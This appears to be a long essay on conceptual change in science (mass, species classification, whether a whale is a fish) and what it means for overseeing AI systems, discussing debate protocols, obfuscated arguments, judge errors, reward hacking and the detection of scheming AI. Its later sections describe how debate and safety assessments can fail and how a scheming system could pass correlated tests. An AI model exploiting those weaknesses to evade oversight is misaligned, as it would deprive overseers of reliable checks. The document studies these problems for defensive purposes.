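The history of mass mostly supports the view that people can test a theory without understanding it. The rival physicists agreed on what a radius was, and the measurements eventually favoured one formula. But the test took about fifteen years from Kaufmann's first attempt, and for some of that time the results favoured the wrong side. In 1906 those who relied on the data alone did worse than Einstein, who doubted the data because he saw how much else his theory explained. This favours learning the new concepts, but not decisively, since Abraham's supporters also understood their theory well and had reasons to trust it.

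An interpreter can translate the Newtonian's "mass" if allowed to use two words for it. An AI system limited to Newton's vocabulary could not truthfully say whether the electron's mass had changed, but it could say how far the electron would be deflected.

Simultaneity is better evidence for the view that overseers can learn. Einstein's definition uses only clocks, mirrors and light. A Newtonian can learn it in an afternoon, far less time than most students need for Newton's concept of force, though applying the definition reliably takes longer. As the pessimist says, nobody can state the claim about the flashes correctly without specifying a frame of reference, but Newtonians could learn to do this, and many did within a few years.

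The pessimist has a stronger case on the choice between Einstein's theory and Lorentz's, because physicists had no test to tell them apart and had to weigh simplicity and scope. How much that matters depends on the decision, since an engineer designing an electron accelerator would order the same magnets under either theory.

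## Species: a change of concept that no single test settles

Unlike the accelerator engineer, officials who protect endangered wildlife cannot set aside a dispute about concepts, because the number of endangered species depends partly on what counts as a species. Biologists who accept the same observations still disagree about that, so better measurements may not settle it.

### How Darwin changed the concept and kept the word

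Many naturalists before Darwin thought species were fixed. Marc Ereshefsky, in *Mystery of Mysteries*, describes their belief that God created an original pair of each sexually reproducing species, while varieties arose later from natural causes. John Ray and the Comte de Buffon thought naturalists could use breeding to distinguish species from varieties. A cross between species would produce sterile offspring, as horses and donkeys do, and a cross between varieties would produce fertile ones.

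The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*, also by Ereshefsky, says that people since Aristotle had believed each species has an essence, a property that all its members share and nothing else has. Some historians dispute this account. According to *"Species" in the Stanford Encyclopedia updated* (2007), the biologist Ernst Mayr largely created it in the mid-twentieth century. Mayr was also the best-known advocate of a rival concept of species.

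Darwin collected counterexamples to the breeding test, including fertile hybrids between species and sterile crosses within a single species. He argued that natural selection produces varieties and species by the same process, so the differences between them form a continuous series. In 1856 he wrote to the botanist Joseph Hooker that naturalists disagreed about species because they were trying "to define the indefinable". He still thought that the groups naturalists called species were real, even though no sharp boundary separated them from varieties.

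The zoologist Louis Agassiz objected in 1860 that if species do not exist, they cannot vary. *Are species theoretical objects* quotes Darwin's irritated reply, in which he called this a "logical quibble" and added, "As if anyone doubted their temporary existence?" Agassiz was still using "species" in its old sense of a fixed kind, and in that sense it does sound contradictory to say that one species gradually turns into another.

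Darwin could have coined a new word, as Hewitt and colleagues recommend for machine concepts. Ereshefsky reports that, according to the historian John Beatty, Darwin kept the word "species" because he wanted to persuade naturalists of natural selection, and reforming their language would have got in the way. Darwin used "species" for whatever competent naturalists called species, so readers could apply his theory to animals they already knew, though some, like Agassiz, misunderstood it.

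### Three ways to count the same lizards

Biologists now agree that species evolve, but they have more than twenty definitions of the word. Three approaches are especially prominent:

- On Mayr's *biological* concept, a species is a group of populations that interbreed with each other but not with other groups.
- On Leigh Van Valen's *ecological* concept, a species is a lineage with its own way of making a living, which natural selection keeps distinct from its neighbours.
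- On the *phylogenetic* concept used here, a species is a small but complete branch of the tree of life, meaning an ancestral population and all its descendants. Biologists call such a branch *monophyletic*.

Suppose three remote islands each have 900 adult lizards. In captivity, lizards from all three mate freely and have fertile young. Genetic tests show that each island's lizards form their own branch, and that the first two branches are closest to each other. Lizards on the first two islands hunt in trees, and those on the third hunt on the ground. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, counts a species as threatened if it has fewer than 1,000 mature individuals.

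| Concept | Likely count | Threatened on numbers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | one species of 2,700 | none |
| Ecological | one of 1,800 and one of 900 | one |
| Phylogenetic | three of 900 | three |

The biologists who produce these counts can agree about every individual lizard. Unlike in the electron case, a better measurement would not help, because each species concept has its own test and biologists have already applied all three to the lizards.

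Biologists who use the same species concept may still count different numbers of species. John Dupré (1999), in *On the Impossibility of a Monistic Account*, asks whether populations too far apart to meet should count as interbreeding just because they could if someone brought them together. A strict follower of Mayr might say no, and count three species. Ereshefsky quotes a phylogenetic definition that refers to the smallest monophyletic groups "deemed worthy of recognition", and a genetic test cannot show which groups are worthy.

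Evidence can still count against a concept. Mayr's species concept, which is based on interbreeding, does not apply to organisms that reproduce asexually, and these may be most of life. It also has trouble with American oaks, several kinds of which have lived side by side for millions of years and remained distinct despite exchanging genes through hybrids. The biologist Michael Ghiselin was willing to call them one large and varied species. Dupré thinks this reply only protects Mayr's concept from the facts, but the reply is consistent, and no further fact about oaks would refute it.

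*A Unified Concept of Species and Its Consequences* (de Queiroz, 2005) argues that all the rival concepts treat species as segments of lineages and differ only over which further properties a lineage needs. In a later paper, de Queiroz makes separate evolution the one defining property. A lineage that splits may acquire its own niche, its own branch of the evolutionary tree and barriers to interbreeding at different times, so these become evidence that a split has happened. Biologists would then disagree only about the period when some of these signs have appeared and others have not.

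This works fairly well for the lizards, which may be partway through a split. It works less well for organisms that reproduce asexually, since a strict follower of Mayr denies that they form species at any stage. Ereshefsky adds that biologists need a criterion to decide when one lineage has become two, and that the criteria they use come from the concepts de Queiroz wanted to unify. If a lizard drifts between islands on a log once a century, biologists still have to decide whether the populations are evolving separately enough to count as two lineages.

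### A species as a single thing

Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull proposed a more radical change. People usually think of a species as a class, like gold. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever and whenever it exists. In *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem*, Ghiselin (1974) argued that a species is instead an individual, which in philosophy means one particular thing with its own place and history. A tiger is then part of its species, roughly as a branch office is part of a firm. The species' name is a proper name, like "France", and the species is not defined by traits such as stripes or teeth.

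In *A Matter of Individuality* (1978), Hull also held that species must be historical entities to play their part in evolution. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the argument, natural selection can make a rare trait common only if parents pass it on, so the generations of an evolving species must be connected by descent. Members of a class need no such connection, since atoms in different galaxies can both be gold. So if species evolve by natural selection, they are not classes.

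On this view, an animal on another planet that matched a tiger gene for gene would not be a tiger, whereas H₂O on another planet would still be water. In April 2025 Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out more than 10,000 years ago, by making 20 edits to the DNA of grey wolves. For Hull, the pups could not be dire wolves, however close the resemblance, because they descend from grey wolves. The company defended the name by using a concept of species based on appearance. Critics and the company could agree about every edit and still disagree about whether the dire wolf had returned.

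This change moves species from one category to another, as the change in the concept of weight did. Chi thinks this kind of change is the hardest to learn. An overseer could memorise all three definitions above and still picture a species as a set of similar animals.

Some philosophers think species are kinds without essences. Richard Boyd treats a species as a cluster of similarities that mechanisms such as interbreeding hold together, which explains why someone who hears that Lizzy is a dog can safely guess that Lizzy has four legs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Boyd puts similarity before ancestry, while biologists who classify organisms usually do the reverse. For example, a caterpillar belongs to the same species as the butterfly it becomes, though the two have little in common.

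### What reclassification does to lists, budgets and laws

*The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies* (Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues, 2004) draws on a literature search for groups of organisms that biologists had classified under both phylogenetic and other species concepts. The phylogenetic surveys recognised 48% more species, with smaller populations and ranges. Dividing the same organisms among 48% more species reduces the average population per species by about a third. Biologists had presumably chosen many of these groups because a new classification looked worthwhile, so the increase might be smaller across all of life.

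With smaller populations, more species meet the Red List's thresholds. Agapow and colleagues estimated that recovering every species then on the US endangered list would cost about $4.6 billion, and that wide use of phylogenetic concepts could raise the cost to $7.6 billion. *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes* asks whether conservation goals also affect classification, with biologists splitting species to help protect them. Species split for that reason would be no less real as evolutionary branches, but people who pay for conservation would want to know the reason.

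In 2014, biologists used genes and the shapes of skulls and shells to divide the alligator snapping turtle into three species. Others re-examined the evidence and accepted a separate species in the Suwannee River, but not the third species. The US Fish and Wildlife Service adopted the two-species classification, and in June 2024 it listed the Suwannee turtle as threatened under federal law, while the more widespread species was still waiting for a decision.

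Merging species can remove legal protection. In 2022 US officials took Johnson's seagrass, a Florida plant, off the threatened list after genetic tests indicated that it belonged to a species widespread in the Indian and Pacific Oceans. This reclassification owed more to new evidence than to a new concept of species. But it decided whether the plant could stay protected, because the Endangered Species Act allows officials to list a distinct population of a vertebrate but not of a plant. The Suwannee turtles, as vertebrates, might have qualified as a distinct population even if nobody had split the species.

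A place on a scientific list does not guarantee a species protection either. *Six Imperiled Species Proposed for Endangered Species Act Protections* (2026), from the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity, reports that the US government had finalised protection for only three species in nearly two years, compared with an average of 34 a year since 1973. The six species had waited between 14 and 19 years just to be proposed for protection. At that pace, splitting one threatened species into three might mostly increase the number of species waiting.

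### Whether several classifications can be right

Pluralists hold that biologists can legitimately classify the same organisms in more than one way. Philip Kitcher says the choice depends on what kind of explanation a biologist wants. A biologist who asks how an eye develops may group organisms by structure, while one who asks how eyes evolved needs to group them by lineage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that structural groups such as males or tree-nesters are useful, but no biologist calls them species.

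Dupré starts with the purposes of classification. One is to store and communicate information. Hearing "fox", for example, tells you a good deal about an animal you have not seen. Another is to map the course of evolution. Biologists once hoped that a single system would do both, but oaks, bacteria and blackberries have made that unlikely. Foresters often care more about local races of a tree than about its species, because races may need different soils or climates. An ecologist might sort several related species of rats into scavengers and insect-eaters, groups that don't match their ancestry. People seem to manage with such overlapping schemes, which is a problem for Kuhn's no-overlap principle.

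Dupré's pluralism is conservative about names. He does not want to make the scavenging rats a species, and he thinks the gain from revising a classification has to outweigh the disruption of changing what familiar words cover. Crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards, so a strict rule that each group must include all descendants of a common ancestor makes birds a kind of reptile. Dupré sees no case for that revision, because crocodiles resemble other reptiles far more than any bird does. A biologist who studies descent could reasonably answer that resemblance is the wrong thing for a classification to record.

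Ghiselin and Hull feared that pluralism would leave biologists with no reason to reject any classification. A common reply is that a discipline's shared aims rule out most classifications. Stijn Conix, in *Radical Pluralism, Classificatory Norms and the Legitimacy of Species Classifications*, doubts that shared aims are enough. Suppose biologists agree to group organisms that face the same selection pressures. Grouping plants by exposure to drought might produce different sets than grouping them by exposure to shade, and the shared aim does not specify which pressure matters or how strong it must be. Conix concludes that researchers settle such points through local decisions about what their work is for.

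That seems right, and it does not make classification arbitrary. If a biologist claims that the lizards on one island form a single branch, a genetic test can show that the claim is wrong. The decision to count branches has to be defended instead by reference to a purpose.

### What the overseer has to ask

Suppose an AI system studies the lizards' genomes and advises a ministry to recognise three species. It predicts that every newly caught lizard will fall into one of the three branches, and it is right each time. These tests support the claim about ancestry, but they don't show that conservation law should protect separate branches. The ministry would be deciding that too if it took the advice, though the system may never have stated it as a claim. An overseer who relied on tests alone would approve the advice without checking this second claim.

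The overseer therefore has to ask what the new classification is for, and who will gain or lose by it. If the budget is fixed, protecting three threatened lizards may take money away from protecting a frog with no close relatives. Landowners on all three islands may face limits on building. An older law that protects the lizard by its former name may now cover only one island. None of these effects is evidence against the genetics, and an expert in genetics may be no better than anyone else at weighing them.

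One could reply that such choices need no deep understanding of biology. The ministry could compare the cost and likely results of each classification without learning what "monophyletic" means. Lawmakers did something similar in the Endangered Species Act, which defines "species" to include subspecies and, for vertebrates, distinct populations, so officials can often protect a group without settling what biologists should call it.

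This is a good reply for a single decision, as long as the description of the consequences doesn't rely on the disputed concept. A forecast that one plan "saves three species" and another "saves one" makes the first plan look better, even if both would save the same 2,700 lizards. The ministry should ask for results in lizards, islands and money. It also needs somebody who knows enough to notice a missing option, such as protecting each island's population without naming any new species. If the AI system writes the whole list of options, the ministry may choose freely among them and never consider the one it would have preferred.

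The reply is weaker when people will keep using a classification after the decision it was made for. Once the ministry has adopted the three-species classification, other people will use the count in trade rules, research grants and later surveys, for purposes nobody considered at the start. Someone who compares the new survey with an old one could easily report that the islands have gained two species. To correct that mistake, a person has to know that the count rose only because the concept of species changed.

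## Whether debate and decomposition work when the dispute is about a concept

The ministry in the lizard example could have two AI systems argue for and against the three-species classification, with its officials as judges. Debate and decomposition are both meant to break such a question into steps that the officials can decide. But when the dispute is about a concept, the last step is often to decide whether something counts as a species, a fish or a prime number, and the judges will decide that using the concept they already have.

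### How a weak judge can reach a strong answer

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose an AI debater, Alice, claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge has no time to test every number, so Alice must say how many of the primes are below 500 and how many are above. If her total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, tells the judge which. Alice then splits that range in half, and the process repeats until, after about ten rounds, only one number is left, perhaps 91, which Alice has counted as a prime. The judge works out that 91 is 7 × 13, and Alice loses.

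Computer scientists sort problems by the resources it takes to solve them. If an AI system simply presents an answer with its evidence, a judge with limited computing time can confirm answers to problems in a class called NP, such as whether a timetable without clashes exists. Irving and colleagues proved that by watching a debate between perfect players, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and there are probably many more of them. If *q* is the question and *H* is the judge, who reads the debate and returns yes or no, the answer to *q* is yes when

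∃*x₀* ∀*x₁* ∃*x₂* … *H*(*q*, *x₀*, *x₁*, *x₂*, …)

Alice can open with a statement *x₀* that lets her answer any reply from Bob (*x₁*) with a further statement *x₂*, and so on until the judge agrees with her. Decomposition can in theory solve the same problems, because a computer can solve them by repeatedly splitting them into smaller ones.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for all these problems, the number of times the judge has to consult the debate grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number of consultations. The drawback is that the whole verdict depends on a few answers from the judge.

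The theorem assumes that those answers are right, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy for debates judged by people.

### When the last step is "Is this an X?"

Mathematicians often used to count 1 as a prime, and Derrick Norman Lehmer's 1914 table of primes begins with it. Suppose the judge learned that definition. Alice says there are 168 primes below 1,000, which is correct by today's definition, and Bob objects. The dispute narrows to whether 1 is a prime. Alice says it isn't, but the judge thinks it is, so Bob wins.

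Alice could rescue this debate by pointing out that the count is 168 or 169 depending on whether 1 is included. She would find it harder to show that the modern definition is better. Mathematicians exclude 1 partly so that every larger whole number is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order. If 1 were a prime, 6 would be 2 × 3 but also 1 × 2 × 3, and many theorems would need an exception. The case for a new concept usually rests on many such advantages, whereas a debate follows one line of argument. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, but they are not sure that this works when the considerations cannot simply be added together.

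A word can also change its meaning partway through a debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements before a judge who can follow only three at a time. In theory, such a judge is still good enough to decide the debate. But if a word means one thing in statement 5 and another in statement 80, every group of three might look fine. The opposing debater could quote the two statements side by side, but this helps only if the debater notices the change and the judge can see why it matters.

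The rules given to judges can make changes in meaning easier to miss. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained AI models on the verdicts of an AI judge. They told the judge that debaters could use standard definitions from an undergraduate mathematics degree without proof, but had to prove any advanced result they cited. The judge decided what needed proof. This is sensible in mathematics, where the definitions are settled, but in a field where they are not, a judge could easily accept a new meaning of a familiar word as standard.

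A further weakness of decomposition is that the person being helped usually writes the smaller questions. Imagine an eighteenth-century chemist who wants to know how much phlogiston there is in 100 grams of tin. The chemist asks one assistant to weigh the tin, another to heat it in air until it has all turned to powder, and a third to weigh the powder. The powder weighs about 127 grams, so the tin seems to have contained minus 27 grams of phlogiston. Each assistant did the job correctly, but none had a reason to ask whether the tin had taken something in. The chemist can at least see that a negative amount is absurd, but would have had no reason to doubt the question if the answer had been positive.

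Debate may do better here because the debaters choose what to argue about. Irving and colleagues point out that it can work even when no person could think of the right smaller questions. A debater who knew about oxygen could raise the possibility that air combines with the tin, and the chemist could test this by heating tin in a sealed vessel. The new concept would then lead to a shared test, as happened with Brownian motion.

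### Flaws that nobody can find

A debate can also fail when the judge's concepts are fine. Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into 100 smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob knows the conclusion is false, but he has only a 1 in 100 chance of challenging the false step. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments arose on their own in debate experiments.

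An early solution made debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, which gave up much of debate's efficiency. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Bob give a probability for each of Alice's smaller claims instead of having to find the flaw. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. In this example, Bob can say 99% for every claim. Nobody could give a more accurate figure for any single claim, but one of them must be false, so the conclusion is certainly false. Bob wins because Alice cannot point to a mistake in his figures.

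An honest Alice could lose in the same way. If her argument is correct but needs all 100 steps, Bob can again assign each a probability of 99% and be only slightly wrong about any of them. She therefore needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in these probabilities. An example is a program that passes many overlapping tests, so no single test is essential. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol will reject some true claims to keep out false ones. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by their original definition of stability.

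This protocol addresses the problem of obfuscated arguments but not the problem of changed concepts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as an *oracle*, whose answers to basic questions count as correct. If the oracle would say that 1 is a prime, Bob benefits from giving that claim a probability near 100%, and Alice will lose if she disputes it.

### A jury decides whether a whale is a fish

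In *Trying Leviathan*, D. Graham Burnett describes a New York jury trial in December 1818 in which two days of argument narrowed to this kind of step. State law required inspectors to check "fish oils" before sale. James Maurice, an inspector, sued Samuel Judd, a merchant who had bought three casks of uninspected whale oil. Judd admitted this but said he owed no penalty because a whale is not a fish.

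Judd's main witness was Samuel Latham Mitchill, the city's best-known naturalist. Mitchill explained why Carl Linnaeus had moved whales from the fishes to the mammals in 1758. Whales breathe with lungs, have warm blood and suckle their young. He told the court that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". Maurice's lawyers could accept all of this anatomy and still argue that whales were fish. They appealed to the Bible and to ordinary speech, in which anything that swam in the sea was a fish, and they emphasized naturalists' disagreements about classification. Whalemen and oil dealers also gave evidence. The jury found for Maurice after about fifteen minutes.

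The jury had to decide whether Judd had broken a law about "fish oils", which depended on what the legislature meant by those words, not on how science classified whales. A juror could have accepted everything Mitchill said about whales and still concluded that the lawmakers used "fish" as most New Yorkers did. On that reading the verdict was reasonable. The best argument against it came from the oil trade, where some dealers used "fish oil" for oil from the livers of cod and similar fish, and called whale oil by its own name. If the legislature used the term as those dealers did, Judd should have won, whether or not whales are fish.

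The legislature soon changed the law to exempt whale oil. This may mean that the jury had misread the legislature's intention, or only that merchants had complained effectively. Either way, the lawmakers could settle the matter by naming the oils they wanted inspected, without deciding what a fish is.

Biologists have since made the question harder. Lungfish are more closely related to whales and people than to salmon, so the strict rule that makes birds a kind of reptile also makes whales and people a kind of fish. Under that rule, Mitchill's comparison of whales with people still holds, but only because both count as fish. A judge who deferred to the best expert of 1818 would have adopted a classification that some later experts would revise.

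The court, like the ministry with its lizards, needed to know what the classification was for. It could have asked why the state inspected oil and whether those reasons applied to Judd's casks. AI debaters could raise such questions too, but only if the rules reward them. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends that admission. Judges could also reward a debater who shows that a question has different answers in different senses, but debaters might then claim ambiguity to avoid a clear question.

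### What the experiments have tested

Irving and colleagues ran the first debate experiment on pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture and argued for different digits by revealing a few pixels to a third program, the judge. The judge was right 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose six pixels, compared with 59.4% when the six were random. Most successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the writing. An honest debater could not prove that a 5 was not an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has ink. In a dispute about a concept, the honest debater may likewise have decisive evidence that cannot be expressed in the judge's vocabulary.

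Debate experiments between 2022 and 2024 gave mixed results. Short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Debates did help when only the debaters could see the text, but they had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate seems to have helped mainly by giving judges facts they lacked.

In the most relevant recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from AI models. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose a statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three short turns, and chose again. For comparison,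 some judges instead talked to a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

| Judges and method | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | no |
| People, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | no |
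| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | no |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

The result for people is encouraging but less solid than it looks. The percentages are consistent with 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after. Because this group started below 50%, some of the rise may have come from unsure people guessing again. The debate group also finished about nine percentage points above the group with a single adviser, but with so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance.

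When Carro and colleagues gave AI judges a false belief to start from, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. AI judges also tend to make the more harmful kind of error, accepting a wrong answer rather than rejecting a right one. This kind made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of the 20 settings reviewed in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

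For a changed concept, the third row of the table, on related questions, matters most. People should do better on these if they have revised their view of the whole topic, not just memorised the outcome of one debate. In one example, a judge who believes that supersonic airliners never existed reads a debate about American policy in the 1970s, then answers a question about an air accident in 2000. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit carries over, because people did about as well on related questions as on the original ones. But the margin of error on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, and the 58.4% was not reliably above chance, so the data are compatible with either substantial transfer or none.

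Even clear transfer would have shown only that people had revised a belief, because the judge in the example knows what a supersonic airliner is and is wrong about whether any existed. The researchers had also told the debaters to argue consistently from an assigned general view, partly to stop them from exploiting ambiguous language. This made the experiment cleaner, but it removed the ambiguity that makes disputes about concepts difficult.

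Carro and colleagues got their best results from groups of people who voted, with more confident votes counting for more. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Voting cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but it cannot correct mistakes that everyone shares. When most of a panel of identical AI judges had the same false belief, adding more judges did not help, and a jury whose members all call whales fish has a similar problem.

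In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and let them consult a model that participants knew was right most of the time. The model alone was right on 75% of the questions, and people who had consulted it were right on 71%. Half of them had first read arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference overall, but it helped when the model was wrong.

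In a second study, 106 freelancers each researched 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes on each one. Those given an AI-written list of things to look up were right 73% of the time, and those without it were right 74% of the time. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

One of the Lojban questions, on translating "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", comes close to a difference in concepts. English "cry" can mean to weep or to shout, and Lojban has separate words for the two. The AI-written list included advice to look up both words, which was good advice because Lojban has dictionaries, but the only definition of an AI system's new concept would come from the system itself.

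Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. They found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. That strategy works badly for overseers with an outdated concept, because they will feel sure of the answer in the very cases where they should ask the model.

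### What AI systems learn from the verdicts

Developers want to use debate to train AI systems, so a judge's mistakes could affect more than one verdict. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* treats training as a long series of questions. The debaters propose an answer to each, argue about it and see the judge's verdict, but never learn the correct answer. The paper proves that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes. For any number *d* above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes if the judge is reliable, but every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* × *k* if the judge is wrong *k* times. Someone learning from ordinary labelled examples can keep the increase close to one mistake per wrong label.

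These results concern occasional errors, but a judge who uses an old concept makes the same error every time. In this theory, such a judge is perfectly reliable about a different question. The debaters could learn after very few losses to count 1 as a prime. They could then win every debate, and the record of verdicts would not reveal the error.

The same paper describes problems on which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating ones learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperation might also suit disputes about concepts, because a debater who wins only if the other loses gains little by explaining that both are right in different senses. But the theory assumes that cooperating debaters want to find the correct answer, and overseers use debate because they cannot be sure of that.

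Lang and Forré would keep the fallible judge and interpret the feedback differently. In their model, an evaluator's score for a piece of behaviour is

score = sum over all features of (how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present) × (how much the evaluator values it)

An evaluator might award 10 points to the robot hand when it is only in front of the ball, believing that it is holding the ball. Ordinary training would assign those points to hovering in front of a ball. Developers who know what the evaluator believed can assign them to grasping instead. Lang and Forré prove that developers can recover the evaluator's values completely if the evaluator's beliefs across many observations cover every combination of features that can occur. Some of those beliefs can be wrong, but every feature that matters must sometimes seem present to the evaluator.

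Developers cannot list everything an evaluator believes, so Lang and Forré suggest using an AI model's internal activity as a stand-in for those beliefs. It would be enough if a simple linear formula could translate the model's features into the person's. To imitate the person's blind spots, developers might prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version. Lang and Forré work this out in theory and in small examples, and they call the suggestion about blind spots the most speculative part.

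Their method corrects false beliefs about the features that a person already has. It might establish that a New York juror counts everything that swims in the sea as a fish, and then apply that rule accurately to animals the juror had never seen. A court interpreting the word "fish" in a law might want exactly that. But the juror would not learn from the method that whales have more in common with cows than with fish, or that this might be a reason to define "fish" differently.

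### An experiment that would test a changed concept

None of these experiments tested judges who had to change a concept, and nobody seems to have run one that did. Researchers could do it with an invented science. Participants would learn about a made-up mineral whose "vigour" makes a pointer swing. The practice samples that push the pointer further would always push it for longer too, so one concept would be enough. The AI debaters would also know about samples that push hard but briefly, or gently for hours. They would argue about whether a particular sample can keep a machine running all day. The honest debater would have to explain that "vigour" covers two properties, how hard a sample pushes and how long, while the dishonest one could just cite how far the pointer swings.

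A second group would instead learn a false fact, such as that blue samples last longer than red ones. The questions would be chosen so that both groups start out equally wrong. If debate helped the second group much more than the first, that would suggest it corrects beliefs better than it changes concepts. A third group would answer twice without seeing a debate, to show how much people improve just by answering again. A fourth would get a short lesson on the two kinds of vigour before the debate. All four groups would then judge new samples, because a person who has only memorised the verdict will fail on those.

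The researchers would need about 170 people in each of two groups to reliably detect a difference of 15 percentage points, if each person answered one question. That is nearly twice as many as seem to have judged the main debates in the October study. The researchers should also let the dishonest debater use "vigour" in whichever sense is convenient, as a real AI system could.

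## When an AI's safety claims use concepts of its own

An overseer who reads that a new AI system is "honest" could be in the same position as a participant in that experiment who reads about "vigour". The researchers behind the claim, some of them AI systems, may have used the word in a sense the overseer has never encountered. Somebody has to decide whether to deploy the system, but nobody can check the claim as mathematicians checked the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because a proof would need an agreed formal definition of honesty and there isn't one.

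### How research can mislead without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people research whether the next generation is safe. The research produces an overall safety assessment of whether the new agents are *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimated risk is low enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their successors. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agents are not scheming and do not sabotage anything, but argue that the plan could still fail because the research could look convincing and contain errors that nobody notices.

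Researchers can't test directly for scheming, since they can't safely give a system a real chance to cause serious harm and watch what it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on models trained to misbehave, and judge what the results imply about the real system. People often get such judgements wrong, and AI agents trained on those judgements will learn to repeat the mistakes. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

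At first, people choose what to measure and the agents try to improve the scores. Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will later propose the measures too, and will write safety assessments that "increasingly drift towards using concepts and structures that are unfamiliar to humans". A flaw in one of these measures would affect all the research that relied on it.

Current experiments are at the first stage. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. People had defined the score, which was 0 if the strong model ended up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it did as well as a model trained on the correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 in five.

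One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, used consistency as a stand-in for truth. The strong model had to say which of two chat replies was better. In its last stage of training, the method favoured versions of the model that chose confidently and made the same choice when the replies appeared in the opposite order. Consistency is a sensible sign of good judgement, but a model that always preferred the longer reply would be just as consistent. Wen and colleagues could tell that the method worked because they had kept the correct answers for the final test. If the agents had been free to make consistency the final test as well, nobody could have told whether the method worked.

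Physicists believed in the ether for decades, and later experiments corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot safely rely on this kind of trial and error. An overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

The danger is greater when many results depend on the same idea. Take the ten papers that Bowkis and colleagues imagine, and suppose an overseer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is scheming. Each paper reports a test. If the theory behind the test is right, a safe system always passes and a scheming system passes half the time. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case every system passes. The new system passes all ten tests.

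If each of the ten tests relies on a different theory, a scheming system has a 55% chance of passing each one and about a 0.25% chance of passing all ten. If the system passes them all, an overseer who initially thought it 20% likely to be scheming should lower that estimate to about 0.06%. But if all ten tests rely on the same theory, a scheming system has about a 10% chance of passing them all, because that theory may be wrong. The overseer's estimate should then fall only to about 2.5%, and a thousand more tests of the same kind could not bring it below 2.4%.

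A new definition of honesty can be a shared assumption of this kind. Checking each paper's experiments would not reveal the problem, and an overseer who had not noticed the new definition would have no reason to treat the papers as related. Existing debate and decomposition methods have no good way to combine such evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest agents might condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could examine closely. That would save reviewers time, but the new studies would still be flawed if they used the same definition.

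### When a theory also changes the standard

Overseers might try to judge a new account of honesty by general standards that don't depend on its concepts. Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* lists five that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (leading to new findings). Kuhn thought these standards were vital but could not settle every choice between theories, because they are imprecise and often conflict.

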